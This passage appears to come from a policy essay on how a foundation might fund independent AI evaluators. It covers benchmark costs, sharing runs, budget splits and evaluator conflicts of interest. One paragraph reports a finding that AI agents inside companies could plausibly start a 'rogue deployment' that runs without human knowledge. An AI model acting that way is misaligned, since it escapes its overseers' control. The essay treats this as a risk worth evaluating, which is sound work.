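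Developers mostly help outside evaluators with free model use. METR says it uses "significant free tokens" for evaluations, research and engineering, and that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have all provided access and tokens. OpenAI gave the Hugging Face investigators $400,000 worth of tokens for one project, which equals about 5% of METR's total spending in 2024.

Investors will fund evaluations that developers want to buy. LMArena (2026) sells its services to AI labs, and by December 2025 customers were using them at a rate of more than $30 million a year. Its clients include OpenAI, Google and xAI, whose models it also ranks. A charitable funder can leave questions about user preferences to investors and spend its money on questions that no developer would pay an outsider to answer.

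### Paying once for the same runs

Several groups often pay to run the same models on the same benchmark. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* describes a developer running the tests, an academic group repeating some of them, an auditor rerunning them for the model versions it cares about, and a journalist checking the leaderboard. They repeat the work because most published results give only a single score, which isn't enough to recount the results or make a paired comparison.

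Every Eval Ever, a project of the EvalEval Coalition, is a common format for evaluation results. Its software checks whether a file follows the format and converts the output of several widely used testing tools into it. Dozens of contributors have added results to the project's public collection.

MLE-bench, the machine-learning test with 75 tasks, illustrates how much groups could save by sharing their runs. An agent gets 24 hours on a GPU for each task, and one run of the benchmark with OpenAI's o1-preview costs about $5,500. Suppose four groups each want three runs of six models at that price. Each group would spend $99,000 on 18 runs, for a total of $396,000. If the first group publishes everything and the other three can reuse two-thirds of it, each of those three pays for only six new runs, or $33,000, and the total falls to $198,000. If preparing the files costs the first group $10,000,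 the four groups still save $188,000.

Halving the number of runs in this way would probably not save more than every method of shortening benchmarks combined, although *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* claims it would. The same article reports that shortening cuts the cost of agent benchmarks by a factor of 2 to 3.5. But sharing keeps the hardest tasks, which shortening tends to remove. It also works for benchmarks like this one, in which the agent has to train models and shortening saves almost nothing.

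Even when results are shared, a group that wants to try a new scaffold or a bigger token budget has to pay for new runs. Transcripts from private benchmarks should go only to approved researchers, to avoid contamination. Someone should also rerun a small random sample, because a developer that contributes results could leave out its worst runs. A funder can require grantees to publish results in a common format, and should include the cost in the grant.

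### Dividing $5 million

The next table shows one way for a foundation to spend $5 million over two years and how the split might change with access. The figures are judgements based on the prices in earlier sections.

| Use | Access stays patchy | Access widens | Access closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small critique grants | $1.0 million | $0.6 million | $1.3 million |
| Pooled model use and GPUs | $0.8 million | $0.4 million | $1.4 million |
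| One human trial | $2.0 million | $2.0 million | $2.0 million, using an open-weight model |
| One evaluator seeking deep access | $1.2 million | $2.0 million | $0.3 million, for legal and standards work |

The first column describes something like the present, when developers let in some evaluators on terms they choose.

A six-month benchmark audit by two people costs about $30,000 plus their pay. If each earns $80,000 a year, six months of pay for both adds $80,000, so $1 million covers nine audits. The foundation could try out more people by paying in stages. It could give eighteen pairs $15,000 each for a month of nearly free checks, then give the best seven another $95,000 each to continue. That would leave $65,000 for experts to review the applications and results.

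The pool would hold $600,000 for tokens and GPUs and $200,000 for an engineer to run the tests and publish the transcripts. At the undiscounted prices used earlier, $600,000 buys ten attempts at each of 100 to 500 tasks, with each attempt using 30 million tokens. Separate token budgets would leave some grantees with money they don't need while others run out. The engineer can also notice when two grantees are about to pay for the same runs.

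The human trial is the riskiest item because it would use 40% of the money to answer one question, and the models it tests will probably be a year old when the results arrive. The same $2 million would pay for 18 more audits. The trial is worth funding only if a developer or government would change its safeguards because of the result. The foundation could first release $300,000 for a pilot, then pay the rest only if the developer agreed in writing to switch off its safety filters and enough novices succeeded in the pilot for the full trial to detect an effect.

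The evaluator would spend $900,000 on three people for a year, at $300,000 each including overheads. This is not extravagant, since METR's best-paid technical employee earned about $244,000 in 2024. The foundation would release the remaining $300,000 first, to pay for security and legal advice.

The trial and the evaluator make up $3.2 million of the plan, and both need a company's permission. But by paying in stages, the foundation would spend only $600,000 before knowing whether it had that permission. If every developer refused, it could move the other $2.6 million to work that doesn't need permission.

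### If access widens or closes

If a law or standard contract gave qualified evaluators a right of access to AI companies, the shortage would then be of people able to use it, so the evaluator's share rises to $2 million. The pool can shrink because evaluators working inside a company would normally run tests on its computers. Small critique grants remain useful because readers will still want someone the developer didn't invite to check the published evidence.

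If developers refused access to their models, a team could still run the trial on an open-weight model after training it not to refuse. The trial's budget is the same in all three columns because most of its cost is fixed. A foundation with half the money should drop the trial, because halving its size would save much less than half the cost and make a clear answer even less likely.

The pool grows most when access closes, because studying open models in depth takes GPUs. The $300,000 for legal and standards work would preserve a chance of regaining access. A foundation could use it to help a regulator that has the power to demand records, which may be more productive than another year of asking companies for them.

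### Who pays the evaluator?

A charitable funder can offer evaluators money that doesn't come from the company they are testing. It can't compete with developers on the size of its grants. Anthropic and Accenture together expect to spend at least $2 billion, 400 times as much as the foundation in the example.

METR takes no payment from AI companies, and it has become stricter about donations from their staff. Its founder and chief executive, Beth Barnes, once wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to donations from individual lab employees, except senior decision-makers, as long as such donations stayed below half of its funding. METR now refuses any donation made by, or at the direction of, a frontier company's employees.

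Barnes also listed free model access as a conflicting incentive. Several labs had given METR free access for general research as well as for particular evaluations, and an organisation that relies on free tokens could lose them if it annoys the company that supplies them. A donor-funded pool removes this problem for released models, because evaluators can pay for access like any other customer. Unreleased models aren't for sale, so evaluators have to accept free access from the company and disclose it.

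Anthropic says it pays Accenture directly because the work is urgent, but that in the long term "funding should come from pooled or government sources" (The Straits Times, *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*). On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter calling for evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". They asked that frontier companies not own or govern an evaluator or have other significant business with it, and that no payment depend on its findings.

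A direct fee doesn't break these conditions if Anthropic pays the same amount whatever Accenture reports. The condition about other business may be harder to meet, because Accenture earns money by helping companies adopt AI, and some of that work could involve Anthropic's models. Accenture is large enough to survive losing the contract, and The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* notes that Accenture is free to work for other developers. Faculty, the part of Accenture that does the evaluations, may depend much more on the contract.

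Many evaluators fall between these arrangements. Epoch AI has done work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, and invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares. It publishes a list of its clients, seeks full editorial independence over anything it can publish, and aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants so that donors don't subsidise companies. A funder could ask every grantee for a list of its clients.

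Under pooled funding, developers would pay into a fund they don't control, and its board would choose the evaluators. An evaluator could then publish an unwelcome report without risking its fee. Brundage and colleagues also want waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and standard terms so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor.

However, no payment scheme changes the fact that companies give evaluators access voluntarily. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that this means "you have to stay on their good side". METR's Hugging Face investigators felt this pressure even though OpenAI wasn't paying them. Refusing payment also doesn't convince everyone that an evaluator is independent. Critics, including former White House AI adviser David Sacks, question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

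Funders can reduce the pressure on evaluators by promising several years of support that will continue even if a company withdraws access. They can also ask grantees to publish what they requested and what the company refused, as Transluce plans to do. A funder that judges evaluators by how many labs have given them access will increase the pressure, because evaluators who publish a harsh report could then lose both their access and their grant.

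### A few strong evaluators or many small groups?

The best argument for concentrating money is that a well-established evaluator can get more access to AI companies. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to private information about how the companies used them. It concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a set of agents runs without human knowledge. A new group would have trouble getting this access from even one company. Each developer also has limited staff to help outside evaluators, so ten small evaluators might each learn less than one large one.

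More money doesn't always make a strong evaluator stronger, though. Barnes once wrote that fundraising partly limited METR's hiring, because AI companies' pay was rising so fast. By autumn 2026, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, METR was struggling to hire enough researchers despite the money it had raised. Higher salaries might help, but paying each of the 25 technical staff named on METR's website $200,000 more would cost $5 million a year, the foundation's whole budget. Some hiring also just moves people between organizations. The 25 include Ryan Greenblatt, who took part in the Hugging Face investigation as a Redwood researcher.

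Small groups can do the cheap work in parallel, and they can criticise the large evaluators. METR's time horizons, for example, influence many forecasts but depend on choices about cheating and human baselines that outsiders can question without access to any lab. However, small grants take up a lot of a funder's time, and several grantees may pick the same famous benchmark. A funder can avoid some of this duplication by publishing a list of what it has already paid for.

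It makes sense for most funders to concentrate their money for deep access in one grant and spread their money for critique across several small ones. The deep-access grant should probably not go to METR at the moment. It would add less than 2% to METR's recent commitments, but it could pay for most of the first year of a second evaluator, which could check METR's conclusions or cover a subject that METR doesn't. The small grants would also help with the hiring shortage, which a larger grant to METR would not. If seven pairs each completed a careful audit, an evaluator could read the work of fourteen people before offering them a job.
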